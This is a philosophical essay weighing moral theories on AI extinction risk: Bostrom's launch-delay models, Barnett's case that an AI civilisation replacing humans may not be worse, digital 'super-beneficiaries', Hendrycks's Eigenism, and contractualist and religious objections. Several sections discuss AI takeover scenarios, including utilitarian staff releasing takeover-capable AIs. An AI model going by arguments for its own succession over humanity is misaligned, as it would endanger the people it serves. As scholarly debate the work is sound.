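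Even a modest concern for future generations greatly lengthens the delay before launch in Bostrom's basic model. One reader reran the model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might live later. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the delay rose from eight months to 11 years. The longer delay reduced people's life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,008, but it also reduced the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%.

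The same reader also compared a 97% chance that everyone dies with the certainty that 97% of people die and the rest live for 1,400 years. In Bostrom's simplest model, the two are equally bad. Most people would probably think the first is worse, because it would almost certainly end humanity, while the survivors in the second could have children and rebuild. People who think this care about something besides how long existing people live.

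Häggström also criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. When a reader made a similar complaint, Bostrom replied that people can study the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it. That is a fair defense of the calculation, but it means a favorable result wouldn't give an AI company permission to go ahead.

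Bostrom likewise states in his paper that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He also leaves the interests of future generations for later work, and Häggström thinks this restriction lets Bostrom disown the reckless conclusions that follow from it. Häggström worries that the paper will encourage powerful people such as Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to rush ahead with AI.

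### Delaying AI and making it safer

Bostrom's two papers show how much the case for delay can depend on whether future people count. In 2003, he calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. His new model implies that, if only existing people count and the risk is 20%, the same reduction justifies a delay of about six months, or nearly two years at the actual death rate.

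This supports part of the critics' case. An effective altruist who wants to halt AI for decades to remove a small remaining risk probably needs to care about future generations or have some other reason, such as the belief that nobody may impose the risk without consent. But a high enough risk estimate can also justify a long delay. Someone who puts the risk at 95% and expects it to fall by only 1% a year should want to wait 31 years, even if she cares only about people now alive and expects success to bring them 1,400 years of life.

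Unlike delay, safety research can lower the risk without making anyone wait longer for the benefits. In Bostrom's basic model, suppose the risk starts at 20% and better research makes it fall by 50% a year instead of 10%. The best delay rises from eight months to 2.6 years, but the risk at launch falls from about 19% to 3%, and everyone's life expectancy rises by about 150 years. People who hope AI will save them from old age therefore have a strong reason to fund safety research, even if they oppose a long pause.

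## Whether utilitarians should object to being replaced by AI

In the longtermist argument, human extinction means the loss of every life that could have followed. That makes sense for an asteroid large enough to destroy all complex life. But if AIs kill all humans, the AIs will still be there, and they might build their own civilisation. In 2025 Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher whose ethics are partly utilitarian, argued that this gives utilitarians much less reason to fear a takeover than effective altruists think. In his view, the usual case for delaying AI isn't really utilitarian.

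### An asteroid and a takeover

As Barnett describes it, the usual case applies Bostrom's argument for putting safety ahead of speed. Delaying AI gives researchers time to make it safer, so the delay is worthwhile even if people now alive miss out on better medicine. His objection has four steps:

1. After a big enough asteroid impact, nobody would be left to create anything of value.
2. AIs capable of overpowering humanity could carry on a civilisation and spread it through space.
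3. Utilitarians care about wellbeing or satisfied preferences, whatever species or material they occur in, so the AIs' lives would count in full.
4. Effective altruists have given little evidence that an AI civilisation would contain less value than a human one.

Barnett agrees that an AI takeover would be a disaster for the people it killed, but denies that it would obviously be a disaster for the long-term future. He suspects that people who assume it would be are relying on an unstated preference for the human species. He accepts that a utilitarian could make a consistent case for delay, but says that effective altruists rarely do.

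The fourth step matters most, because even a slight difference in value between the two civilisations could decide the question. In Bostrom's example of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, lowering the risk of extinction by 10<sup>−8</sup> saves 100 million lives in expectation if extinction leaves nothing behind. If an AI civilisation would be 99% as valuable as a human one, lowering the risk of a takeover by the same amount is worth 1% of that, or a million lives, which is still far more than the 80 expected lives of people now alive. But if the AI civilisation would be 1% more valuable, the same reduction would lose the equivalent of a million lives. A total utilitarian can therefore fear a takeover without thinking AI lives are worthless, but she has to expect the AIs' future to be worse on average.

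Barnett thinks the uncertainty is symmetrical, since an AI civilisation could be much better or much worse than ours. He recommends suspending judgment until there is stronger evidence. Someone who uses expected value still has to assign a value to both the human future and the AI one. If she values them equally, the interests of people now alive decide the matter.

### Utility monsters

There are reasons to think an AI civilisation could contain far more wellbeing than ours. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) starts from an old objection to utilitarianism. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gains so much from everything it consumes that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone else to it. Shulman and Bostrom call such a being a super-beneficiary and describe nine ways in which digital minds (conscious minds that run on computers)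 could become one.

The simplest reason digital minds might have more well-being than people is that they could need less energy. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of life instead of one. Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster than people, and so fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. They might feel more intense pleasure too. Evolution may have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having more offspring, while no single meal improves them nearly as much. Engineers could design minds without that imbalance.

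Once such beings exist, Shulman and Bostrom write, a simple utilitarianism implies that people should give them everything and let humanity perish when it is no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom don't recommend this, and compare three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving all resources to these super-beneficiaries, and giving the super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans the rest. A total utilitarian would consider the third policy 99.99% as good as the second. Ordinary people might consider it at least 90% as good as the first, because even a tiny share of such a rich future would far exceed everything humanity has now. Both should therefore prefer the third policy to a coin flip between the first two.

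People who reject utilitarianism face a version of the same problem. If digital minds have equal moral status and multiply quickly, equal voting rights would soon give them political control, and an equal basic income would shrink until humans couldn't live on it. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (2025), find a similar difficulty in three recent books on the moral standing of animals and AI. All three books endorse general principles that could give human interests very low priority, but play down this implication.

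A contractualist's response depends on the kind of super-beneficiary, though. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as a single being, but then count large numbers of digital minds as one way of producing them. A contractualist who refuses to add up different people's complaints could deny that a trillion ordinary digital minds outweigh one human, but would find it harder to dismiss a single mind with far more at stake than any human has.

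### Hendrycks's warning about AI companies

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), he argues that utilitarians at AI companies are a danger to humanity. They might not want people to die out, but nobody can control the outcome precisely enough to guarantee a compromise like Shulman and Bostrom's. Hendrycks imagines that voters decide to keep humans in charge of AI. Utilitarian employees who thought this would sacrifice an enormous amount of future happiness might release AIs capable of taking over, and accept the risk of extinction. He wants the US government to block utilitarians' influence once AI can do more of the research itself.

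Hendrycks is right about what the theory implies here. A total utilitarian ranks a world that belongs entirely to super-beneficiaries slightly above one in which humans keep 0.01%. She would agree to the compromise to avoid conflict, or because her theory might be wrong, but not because she places special value on human survival. However, Hendrycks presents the compromise as a way for utilitarians to avoid an unpopular conclusion. He leaves out Shulman and Bostrom's warning that a naive way of respecting digital minds "could be disastrous for humanity", and their discussion of how to stop either side from overriding the other's interests.

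Hendrycks's evidence about people is weaker than his reading of the theory. He cites, for example, the utilitarian Matthew Adelstein, who has proposed handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs", and Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, who has written that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. Hendrycks acknowledges that Davidson was comparing AI with a single human ruler rather than with democracy. For the companies, he mostly lists personal connections between Anthropic's staff and founders of effective altruism, including marriages and a shared house. He quotes nobody at a company who would accept extinction on utilitarian grounds, and concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would.

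He infers from the theory that they would choose AIs over humans if they couldn't have both, but people who favor consequentialism don't always accept its harsher implications, as philosophers' answers about the footbridge case showed.

The essay's only figures on how common such views are come from Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley. He estimates that roughly 10% of people who work in AI would accept the end of humanity because they expect AIs to be morally better than us, and about 5% because they expect AIs to be fitter to survive. AI Frontiers reports no survey behind either number, so they should be treated as one researcher's impressions. Hendrycks counts the 10% as evidence of utilitarian thinking, but a person might call AIs morally superior because she expects them to be kinder or more honest than people, without believing that morality means maximizing total wellbeing.

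### People who welcome AI successors

Critch's 5% belong to an older tradition that doesn't depend on utilitarianism. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1989 cheerfully predicted that humanity was in its last century and suggested how to help the process along. He saw intelligent machines as the children of our minds. The computer scientist Rich Sutton, who won the Turing Award, has said that succession to AI is inevitable and that people shouldn't resist it. Some accelerationists hold a similar view because they want more intelligence or complexity in the universe, whether or not it makes anyone happier.

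In a Wall Street Journal essay described in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the writer David Price calls people who believe humans should make way for AI "cheerful apocalyptics". The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, thinks that few people hold this belief but that those few have great influence. Most effective altruists disagree with them and consider human extinction a catastrophe.

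### Utilitarian reasons to object

A utilitarian can reply that the AIs most likely to kill everyone are unlikely to create much happiness. In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a forum discussion of Hendrycks's essay, one commenter argues that people who want a flourishing superintelligence still have to solve the alignment problem, because a misaligned system will pursue some arbitrary goal rather than anyone's wellbeing. Another answers that an AI could pursue its own wellbeing very successfully and still wipe out humans.

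Barnett adds that future AIs' goals won't be arbitrary, since developers will train them on human data. He asks for evidence about what those goals will be, and notes that AIs might turn out to be more utilitarian than people are. He also thinks that satisfied preferences have value, so AIs could add a great deal of it without trying to make anyone happy. But much would then depend on how many AIs there were. A galaxy with one machine that had all the paperclips it wanted might count as one satisfied mind, whereas a human civilisation of the same size could contain trillions.

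The AIs might also feel nothing. Barnett accepts that this would be a good reason for a utilitarian to prefer humans, but he says effective altruists seldom develop the argument. Many of them believe that the right computations are enough for consciousness, and on that view conscious AI is more likely. He also points out that the usual arguments for AI risk assume AIs will have preferences of some kind. His critics reply that a thermostat could be said to have preferences in that sense, and that nobody knows which kinds of preferences matter morally.

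Even a fairly high probability of AI consciousness leaves a large difference in expected value between the two futures. If AIs have a 50% chance of being conscious, and would otherwise have lives as good and as numerous as ours, their civilisation has half the expected value of a human one. But if the AIs would be super-beneficiaries with 100 times as much wellbeing as humans, even a 10% chance of consciousness would give their civilisation ten times the expected value of ours.

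But humans who remained in control could create happy digital minds too. So utilitarians should compare a future that people shape, perhaps with many such minds in it, with one that a misaligned AI shapes. People might do worse than the AI if they banned digital minds or created them for cheap labor. Shulman and Bostrom worry that companies would delete obsolete minds and replace them with more profitable ones, so that enormous numbers would die young. They also warn that computers could produce misery beyond anything humans experience. Specialists disagree about whether digital minds' lives would be good on balance, but lean slightly towards thinking they would.

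Uncertainty is also a reason to avoid irreversible steps. Suppose a human future is worth 1, and an AI civilisation is equally likely to be worth 2 or 0. Handing over control now has an expected value of 1, the same as keeping it. If people could first learn which the AI civilisation would be worth, they could hand over control only in the good case, and the expected value would rise to 1.5 (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1). Barnett's symmetry therefore supports waiting, provided that people can learn the answer and would act on it. Hendrycks's imaginary voters would not act on it, because they keep humans in charge whatever happens.

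The most obvious objection to a takeover is that it would kill eight billion people. Barnett agrees that this would be terrible, but he thinks the same concern for living people can count against delaying AI. Suppose AI has a 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and a ten-year pause would halve it. The pause would lower everyone's risk of death by one percentage point, but during those ten years about 680 million people, or 8.3% of the world's population, would die of other causes. If AI could have saved them all, which is a generous assumption about medicine, the pause would cause more deaths than it prevented unless it lowered the risk by at least 8.3 percentage points. Still, concern for existing people clearly doesn't settle the question by itself. For a total utilitarian, eight billion deaths are also a small loss compared with 10<sup>16</sup> future lives.

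### Other grounds for fearing extinction

Whether utilitarians regret the end of humanity depends partly on what "humanity" means. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes the process of going extinct, in which people suffer and die, from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone thinks the process would be bad. Total utilitarians usually think the state would be bad too, because it would prevent so many good lives. But Torres notes that some of these utilitarians count as favoring extinction if "humanity" means only our species, not its successors. According to AI Frontiers, researchers at Bostrom's former institute sometimes used "x-risk" for threats to all intelligent life from Earth and "hx-risk" for threats to humans.

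If Barnett is right, an effective altruist who fears human extinction because of its effect on the long-term future needs another premise, such as that AI minds would feel nothing, suffer, or create less value than people would. In the 2022 survey, respondents who believed that most of the future's value lies in digital minds tended to give AI higher ratings. That makes sense if these respondents hope for happy digital minds but doubt that a misaligned AI would create them.

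The premise could also be a commitment from outside utilitarianism. One of Barnett's critics valued the survival of human civilisation above an AI civilisation that had killed everyone. The critic said that the case against extinction should rest on common-sense morality, because utilitarianism isn't fully trustworthy in extreme situations. For people who hold this view, utilitarianism doesn't explain the fear of extinction and could even weaken it.

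Barnett doubts that most people care much about the species as such. He imagines a choice between two futures. In the first, everyone now alive enjoys 100 years of utopia and then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens colonize the world. In the second, everyone now alive is tormented for two years and then replaced by new humans. He expects most people to choose the first. They probably would, but people who wouldn't endure torment to preserve the species might still make a smaller sacrifice for it.

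### Eigenism

Hendrycks has his own alternative to utilitarianism. In Hendrycks (2026), *Eigenism*, he proposes that people and AIs should care about others in proportion to how much of their own identity those others carry. If *w* is someone's wellbeing and *c* is their connectedness to you, you should maximize

*S* = *c*₁*w*₁ + *c*₂*w*₂ + *c*₃*w*₃ + …

An egoist sets *c* at 1 for herself and 0 for everyone else, while a utilitarian sets it at 1 for everyone. Hendrycks wants something in between, and measures connectedness by shared information such as memories, values and habits. His preferred version divides the credit for each piece of information among everyone who carries it, so a memory that only you and your sister share connects you to her much more closely than a language with a billion speakers connects you to any one of them.

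Hendrycks tries to prevent replacement by applying the same formula to communities. Suppose a billion people have a wellbeing of 10 each, and a fifth of their community's identity consists of common knowledge that any AI would share. Someone then adds 100 trillion AIs with a wellbeing of 1 each. Total wellbeing rises about 10,000-fold, but the community's score on Hendrycks's measure falls from 10 to 8.2, because nearly all the credit for the common knowledge shifts to the AIs, which are less happy than the people. Adding more AIs barely changes the score further.

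This counts against replacement by huge numbers of barely happy AIs, but not necessarily by utility monsters. If the AIs in the example had a wellbeing of 1,000 each and replaced the humans entirely, the score would be 200 (a fifth of 1,000), far above the original 10. Any wellbeing above 50 would favor replacement. Hendrycks thinks an alien utility monster would have no connection to the community, but an AI that had learned from human writing would have some. He also suggests a variant that gives irreplaceable individuals a nearly absolute right not to be sacrificed, which would protect humans better than the basic formula.

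Eigenism gives people a reason to fear extinction that doesn't depend on strong longtermism. Connectedness fades over time, so Hendrycks thinks people owe much more to their grandchildren than to strangers a million years from now. Whether or not his theory is correct, his example is evidence that some people who are neither utilitarians nor longtermists worry about AI killing everyone.

Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, makes several objections in *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*. Similarity doesn't seem to matter morally. If two alien species can suffer equally, it would be strange to care more about the one whose brains resemble ours. Dividing the credit among copies would also imply that making a million copies of someone being tortured, all in the same agony, adds almost nothing to the harm. And Adelstein thinks a parent should help a child for the child's sake,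 not because the child carries part of the parent's identity.

According to the same critique, Hendrycks's estimates imply that you should care about yourself around 360 billion times as much as about a foreign stranger. A commenter in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* calculates that they give the family dog about three-quarters as much weight as all strangers from different cultures combined. Hendrycks describes his estimates as illustrative, and less extreme ones would avoid the worst of these results. But more equal weights would also bring Eigenism closer to the impartial view that he fears could lead utilitarians to accept replacement.

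## Rights, consent and duties to future people

People who reject utilitarianism can object to dangerous AI without working out how much value an AI civilisation would contain. They can argue that nobody has the right to gamble with other people's lives:

1. It is wrong to expose people to a serious risk of death unless they consent or stand to gain enough to justify the risk.
2. Anyone who builds AI that might kill everyone exposes everyone to such a risk.
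3. So developers who build it without meeting either condition wrong the people they endanger, even if the expected benefits to humanity as a whole are larger than the expected harm.

On this view, developers do wrong by taking the risk, even if no disaster follows. Riedener (2021), in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, gives the example of throwing stones off a cliff, which is wrong even if the stones would kill passersby in only 5% of cases. The median risk of catastrophe that AI researchers gave in the 2023 survey was also 5%.

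Lawyers can make a similar argument. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes the human right to life as the starting point for states' duty to regulate AI that threatens human existence, because all other rights flow from it. The paper also notes that human rights law permits the use of AI and might even favor it, for instance to control disease outbreaks, so the right to life can also support using AI.

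### Driving and aviation

A ban on all imposed risks would forbid much of ordinary life. Every driver endangers pedestrians, and airliners occasionally crash onto people on the ground. Nobody asks each of these people for permission, and if everyone had a veto, one person could stop all flights.

The philosopher Johann Frick's explanation of why mass vaccination is permissible also helps with these cases. When millions of people receive a vaccine, it will almost certainly seriously harm a few of them. But beforehand, getting it is often in each person's interest, so doctors can justify the program to everyone. Similarly, a woman who never drives still benefits from ambulances and food deliveries, and the risk to her from traffic is small. But she has no such reason to accept the risk from the driver in Riedener's example, who speeds through a crosswalk to be on time for a faculty meeting.

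The risk from AI may be larger than the risk from driving. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, an American's chance of dying in a car accident over ten years is about 0.1%, and a 5% chance of extinction is 50 times as high. But the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, which is close to the ten-year risk from driving. The argument from imposed risk therefore depends on a forecast, even though it doesn't depend on counting future people.

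Regulators also have far more control over cars and planes than over AI. They license drivers and pilots, inspect vehicles, and can ground an aircraft model after a crash. Airlines can compensate the victims' families. If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake or receive compensation.

The condition about benefits is harder to apply. If AI might give people far longer lives, taking even a high risk could be in each person's interest, as with Frick's vaccine. But a surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, even if the operation would probably do her good. Someone who prefers the 40 years she expects could refuse the gamble on AI in the same way.

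An AI developer can't limit the danger to people who agree to it, the way a surgeon can operate only on patients who consent. If getting everyone's consent is impossible, the closest substitute is probably a decision by governments that answer to the people at risk. Governments already make such decisions when they approve an airport or a nuclear power station over some residents' objections. A company that relies on its own judgment lacks even that authority, so even people who think the gamble is a good one can object to a company taking it for them.

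This argument doesn't explain why extinction would be worse than the same number of separate deaths. A woman with a 5% chance of dying has much the same complaint whether she would die alone or with everyone else.

### Hans Jonas's ban on gambling with humanity

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that ethics needed a separate rule about humanity's survival. In *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), he argued that modern technology raised questions that earlier ethics had not faced. He developed his answer in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He was thinking mainly of biotechnology and of slow ecological damage from growth in production, consumption and population. He worried less about nuclear war because people already feared it.

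For Jonas, people's basic duty is to act so that the effects are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". He specifies "genuine" because people could survive in a condition that had destroyed what was worth preserving about them. Under uncertainty, he gives forecasts of bad outcomes priority over forecasts of good ones, because the stakes are enormous and people can't predict the consequences of their technology well enough. He also bans outright any gamble that stakes "the existence or the essence of man as a whole" (quoted in Dinneen 2014, *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*).

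Jonas's "heuristics of fear" is a method for working out what to protect. He thinks people recognise what they don't want much sooner than what they do want, so they should imagine possible catastrophes to discover what they value. This takes deliberate effort because people won't share the fate of distant generations and don't feel attached to them.

Unlike longtermism, Jonas's rule doesn't involve adding up lives. He wants humanity to continue, but a future with one billion people at a time could satisfy him as well as one with 10<sup>23</sup>. He would also forbid Bankman-Fried's double-or-nothing bet on the Earth, even with a 99% chance of winning. Similarly, a trustee managing an orphan's inheritance may risk part of the money but not all of it, however good the odds.

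Jonas's justification starts from biology. He argues that living things have purposes, and that it is better for purposes to exist than not. Only human beings can take responsibility for other living things, he says, so their first duty is to make sure that beings capable of responsibility continue to exist. Dinneen points out that Jonas admitted in an endnote that he was exploiting his readers' spontaneous preference for purpose over purposelessness. In *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* (2019), Bertrand Guillaume says Jonas never showed that reason alone could establish these claims, and finds traces of religion in them. A reader who rejects the argument from biology could still accept the ban, for example because she believes no generation owns humanity.

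The ban may also be too strict. Jonas is often said to have laid the foundation for the precautionary principle, which lets governments act against an environmental danger before scientists are certain of it. But Bertrand Guillaume notes that governments applying that principle balance costs and adjust their measures as knowledge improves, whereas for Jonas the mere possibility of the worst case is enough. Taken literally, his ban would rule out any research that could conceivably lead to extinction, however unlikely that was, and so neglects low probabilities in the same way as Pascal in the Pascal's mugging thought experiment. It also gives no guidance when both options could end humanity, for example if AI might kill everyone but might also stop an engineered plague. A milder ban could cover only dangers that many informed people take seriously, which would still include AI.

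### People who never exist

Jonas's duty is to humanity as a whole, whereas contractualists ask whether some individual could reasonably object. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) considers four possible objections to extinction: that it would prevent millions of people from being born, that it would end rational life and civilisation, that it would cause existing people pain or death, and that it would cause them psychological trauma. She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two.

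For a contractualist, an act is wrong only if somebody has a complaint against it, and people who never exist can't complain of missing out on life. The end of civilisation may be a great loss, but a contractualist counts only losses to someone. Extinction would apparently wrong nobody if everyone freely decided not to have children and nobody suffered as a result, whereas if an AI killed everyone, all of its victims would have a complaint.

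*On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2019) challenges the assumption that merely possible people have no claims of this kind. But if possible people do have such claims, a couple who choose not to have children would owe a justification to every child they might have had.

Even then, each claim would be extremely weak. Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF*, by Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author, points out that a man produces about two trillion sperm in his lifetime and a woman has about 350,000 eggs. Two parents could therefore conceive about 7 × 10<sup>17</sup> genetically different children. Preventing extinction barely changes the chance that any particular one will be born.

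### How contractualists discount complaints

Emma Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, argues that contractualism conflicts with most of longtermism even if we assume that future people have the same kinds of complaints as people now alive and that the size of the future population is fixed. The conflict arises because contractualists don't add different people's complaints together.

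Curran imagines 100 million people who each have a 0.005% risk of developing a fatal disease. A cheap pill would remove the risk for all of them. Arthur already has the disease, and an expensive treatment is almost certain to cure him. There is only enough money for one. The pill would save 5,000 people on average (100,000,000 × 0.00005), so a utilitarian would choose it.

On one version of contractualism, called ex ante, the strength of a complaint depends on how much the person expects to lose before anyone knows who will fall ill. Suppose that everyone would otherwise live for another 40 years:

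- one person who doesn't get the pill: 40 years × 0.00005 = 0.002 years, or about 18 hours
- Arthur, if he doesn't get the treatment: 40 years × 0.99999 ≈ 40 years

Arthur's complaint is about 20,000 times as strong as anyone else's. Since the 100 million smaller complaints may not be added together, he gets the treatment.

On the other version, called ex post, what matters is how likely it is that somebody will suffer the harm, whoever it turns out to be. If each person's risk is independent of everyone else's, about 5,000 people will almost certainly die without the pill. Each of them has a complaint about as strong as Arthur's, and many contractualists think it right to save the greater number when complaints are equal. But a rogue AI, like an asteroid, would kill everyone or no one. If the disease worked that way, there would be a 99.995% chance that nobody died, and Curran would discount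 all 100 million complaints accordingly. The result depends on both the theory and the kind of risk:

| Theory | Each person's risk is independent | Everyone dies or no one does |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Pill | Pill |
| Ex ante contractualism | Arthur | Arthur |
| Ex post contractualism | Pill | Arthur |

Longtermist projects usually make only a tiny difference to any future person's prospects, so Curran thinks helping someone like Arthur takes priority on either version. She allows some exceptions, such as leaving money in trust for future people. She also thinks the ex post version has the advantage of blocking Pascal's mugging.

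When risks are imposed on people, however, ex post contractualism seems to have the awkward consequence that aviation is harder to justify than a machine with a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. Aviation will almost certainly kill somebody on the ground eventually, and that person's complaint has nearly full strength. The machine would leave eight billion people with complaints, but each would be discounted by 99.9%.

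### The volcano objection

Curran considers another objection to her argument. A volcano has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all ten million people in a city. A government can either protect the city or pay for the treatment that will save a dying man named Donald. Protecting the city would save 5,000 lives on average, and most people would expect the government to do it, but contractualism seems to require saving Donald.

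Curran says this is hard to accept and offers two replies. The first is that a government can judge a whole program of disaster protection at once. One volcano project will probably save nobody, but a program covering many cities will almost certainly save somebody eventually. She doubts that longtermists could use the same defense, because they would need an impractically large number of projects before they could expect even one to succeed. She also admits that a program with only a 70% chance of saving lives might not qualify, and that officials could add useless projects to a program that does.

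Her second reply is that disaster preparation and longtermist projects have a small chance of saving anyone for different reasons. Engineers know how to make buildings withstand earthquakes, and planners know how to evacuate a city. Such measures will help if disaster strikes, and over a long enough period it probably will. Longtermist projects are unlikely to help because people can't reliably control the distant future, and waiting longer doesn't change that.

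This distinction is less clear for AI. Nobody knows whether a given piece of safety research would stop a superintelligent machine from killing people, so funding it resembles Curran's longtermist projects. But an enforced ban on building such a machine would prevent the disaster for as long as it lasted. A contractualist could therefore be skeptical of safety research and still favor a ban.

### Malaria nets or AI safety

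Rethink Priorities applies the ex ante version to donors and concludes that contractualists should usually give to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets, rather than fund work on extinction risk. In one of its examples, Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, 200 other people each have a 1% chance, and someone can save either Amy or the 200. Helping the 200 would prevent two deaths on average and helping Amy only half a death, but Amy has by far the strongest claim.

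The nets take Amy's place in the comparison because they do much more for each person. Suppose $1 million of nets protects 400,000 children and saves 180 of them, each of whom would otherwise have lived another 60 years. The table compares this with some other ways of saving lives, assuming 40 more years for everyone else:

| Action | Fall in each person's chance of dying | Expected gain per person |
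|---|---|---|
| A $1 million AI safety project | 1 in 10 million | 2 minutes |
| $1 million of malaria nets | 1 in 2,200 | 10 days |
| A treaty that cuts the risk from AI from 5% to 4% | 1 in 100 | 5 months |
| Treatment for Arthur | Almost 1 | 40 years |

On these figures a contractualist donor should prefer the nets to the safety project by a wide margin, because she can't add up the two minutes that each of eight billion people would gain from the project. But the treaty does more for each person than the nets do. Rethink Priorities concedes that work on AI would beat work on global poverty if it reduced a high enough risk to people now alive by enough, though it doubts that most people's estimates are that high.

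The last row suggests that the argument goes too far. If Arthur's treatment cost $1 million, a strict contractualist would choose it over nets that would save 180 children, and over the treaty, which would save 80 million people on average. Rethink Priorities notes that contractualists can add up claims to some extent when those on each side are close in strength, so that many people with a 49% chance of death could outweigh one with a 50% chance. But five months isn't close to 40 years. Someone who finds these results absurd also has a reason to doubt the argument for nets, since it relies on the same ban on adding up claims.

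### Duties that reach into the future

Curran uses the term deontic longtermism for the claim that people are often morally obliged to choose whatever most improves the prospects of people in the far future. Greaves and MacAskill defend this claim with their principle about high stakes. A strict contractualist would reject that principle because it relies on adding up benefits.

Another defense starts from the duty not to harm. A man who buries a bomb with a timer set for 200 years wrongs the people it will injure, even though none of them has been born. By the same reasoning, a company may not build an AI that would oppress later generations. This argument applies better to tyranny than to extinction, because people who never exist can't be victims.

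Riedener avoids this problem by looking for something wrong with extinction besides harm to individuals. He draws on the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas to argue that humanity would do wrong in three ways if it wiped itself out.

On Aquinas's view, humanity would do wrong in three ways if it caused its own extinction. The first is that it would fail to fulfil its purpose. Aquinas thought people's natural inclinations, including the inclination to have and raise children, reveal God's plan. Individuals may remain celibate, but humanity as a whole has a duty to continue. The second is pride, which Aquinas considered the worst sin. People who lost control of their own technology would have overestimated their powers and made a decision about life and death that belongs to God. The third is that they would destroy the most valuable part of the physical creation, the only part made in God's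 image. For Aquinas, a world of flourishing societies differs in kind from one that contains a single contented lizard, whereas for a utilitarian the difference is only one of degree.

Riedener thinks Christians can accept all this without sharing Aquinas's views on sex or the death penalty, and that people with no religion might believe something similar about human purposes and human worth. He also argues that faith in God doesn't excuse humanity from taking care, just as it doesn't excuse drivers from stopping at red lights. Nor does he excuse developers because they don't intend to kill anyone, since Aquinas held people responsible for deaths they caused by failing to take due care.

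Riedener sets aside cases in which a non-human intelligence replaces humanity, and leaves open whether the universe would lose or gain value if a more perfect form of reason took our place. His third argument may therefore not apply if AIs killed everyone and built their own civilisation. The first two still seem to apply, because humanity would have failed to continue and would have lost control of what it made.

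### From developers to donors

Most of these theories support the caution claim more readily than the priority claim. A developer who endangers people without their consent may violate their rights, but a donor doesn't violate anyone's rights by funding bed nets instead of AI safety. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential risk for non-consequentialists* suggests that non-consequentialists have little to say about how to rank good causes because much of their ethics is about what people must not do, but adds that most of them still care about consequences.

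Contractualism doesn't always support even the caution claim. Suppose a woman will die this year unless AI produces a cure, and faster development would give her a 50% chance of living but expose everyone else to a 5% risk of death. Her claim is stronger than any other individual's, so a contractualist who only compared claims would side with her. The contractualist could avoid this by adding that she has no right to be saved by a method that endangers other people. Many deontologists would agree, but that principle is separate from the comparison of claims.

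These theories also give some support to the priority claim. A contractualist might put AI first because she thinks the risk is high and that she can greatly reduce it, or because she wants to prevent something worse than death. Rethink Priorities finds it plausible that someone whose risk of 50 years of torture could be cut from 0.02% to 0.01% has a stronger claim to help than someone whose risk of dying now could be cut from 20% to 10%. But it doubts that AI is likely enough to cause such torture for this to change a donor's priorities.

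Riedener provides the strongest exception. Christians who give priority to people close to them might object that extinction is too remote a concern for their charity. He replies that reducing the risk falls under the duty not to destroy humanity rather than under charity, and that this duty, like the duty not to kill, doesn't weaken with distance in time. Generosity elsewhere can't make up for breaking it, just as giving to famine relief can't make up for reckless driving. Riedener concludes that Christians have strong reasons to fund existential risk reduction rather than, say, disaster relief.

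This conclusion depends on treating humanity as a single agent. Riedener assumes that the duty belongs to humanity collectively and doesn't settle what each individual owes. A nurse who has never worked on AI isn't endangering anyone, so she seems to have fulfilled her own duty already. A collective duty might still require her to vote for strict laws and pay her share of the taxes that enforce them, while leaving her free to give to malaria charities. People who create the danger would owe more. An engineer at an AI company who thinks its next system might kill everyone can't make up for helping to build it by donating part of her salary to buy malaria nets.

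## Virtue, tradition and common sense

The argument from consent can't explain why many people feel that human extinction would be much worse than the same number of separate deaths. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that even if humanity survives, billions of people will die, many of them horribly, but others will outlive them. For a total utilitarian, humanity's survival matters because of all the good lives still to come. Other people explain its importance by what they owe to their ancestors, the value of humanity itself, or their faith.

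### Toby Ord's five grounds

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord gives five reasons to protect humanity. Extinction would kill billions of people now alive. It would destroy a future in which people could live far better than they do today. It would end projects that earlier generations began and no single generation can finish, such as understanding the universe and building a just world. Letting it happen would show that our civilisation lacks prudence and patience. And if there is no other intelligent life, the universe would lose the only beings able to understand it or to protect other life on Earth. A total utilitarian's case rests mainly on the second reason, the loss of the future.

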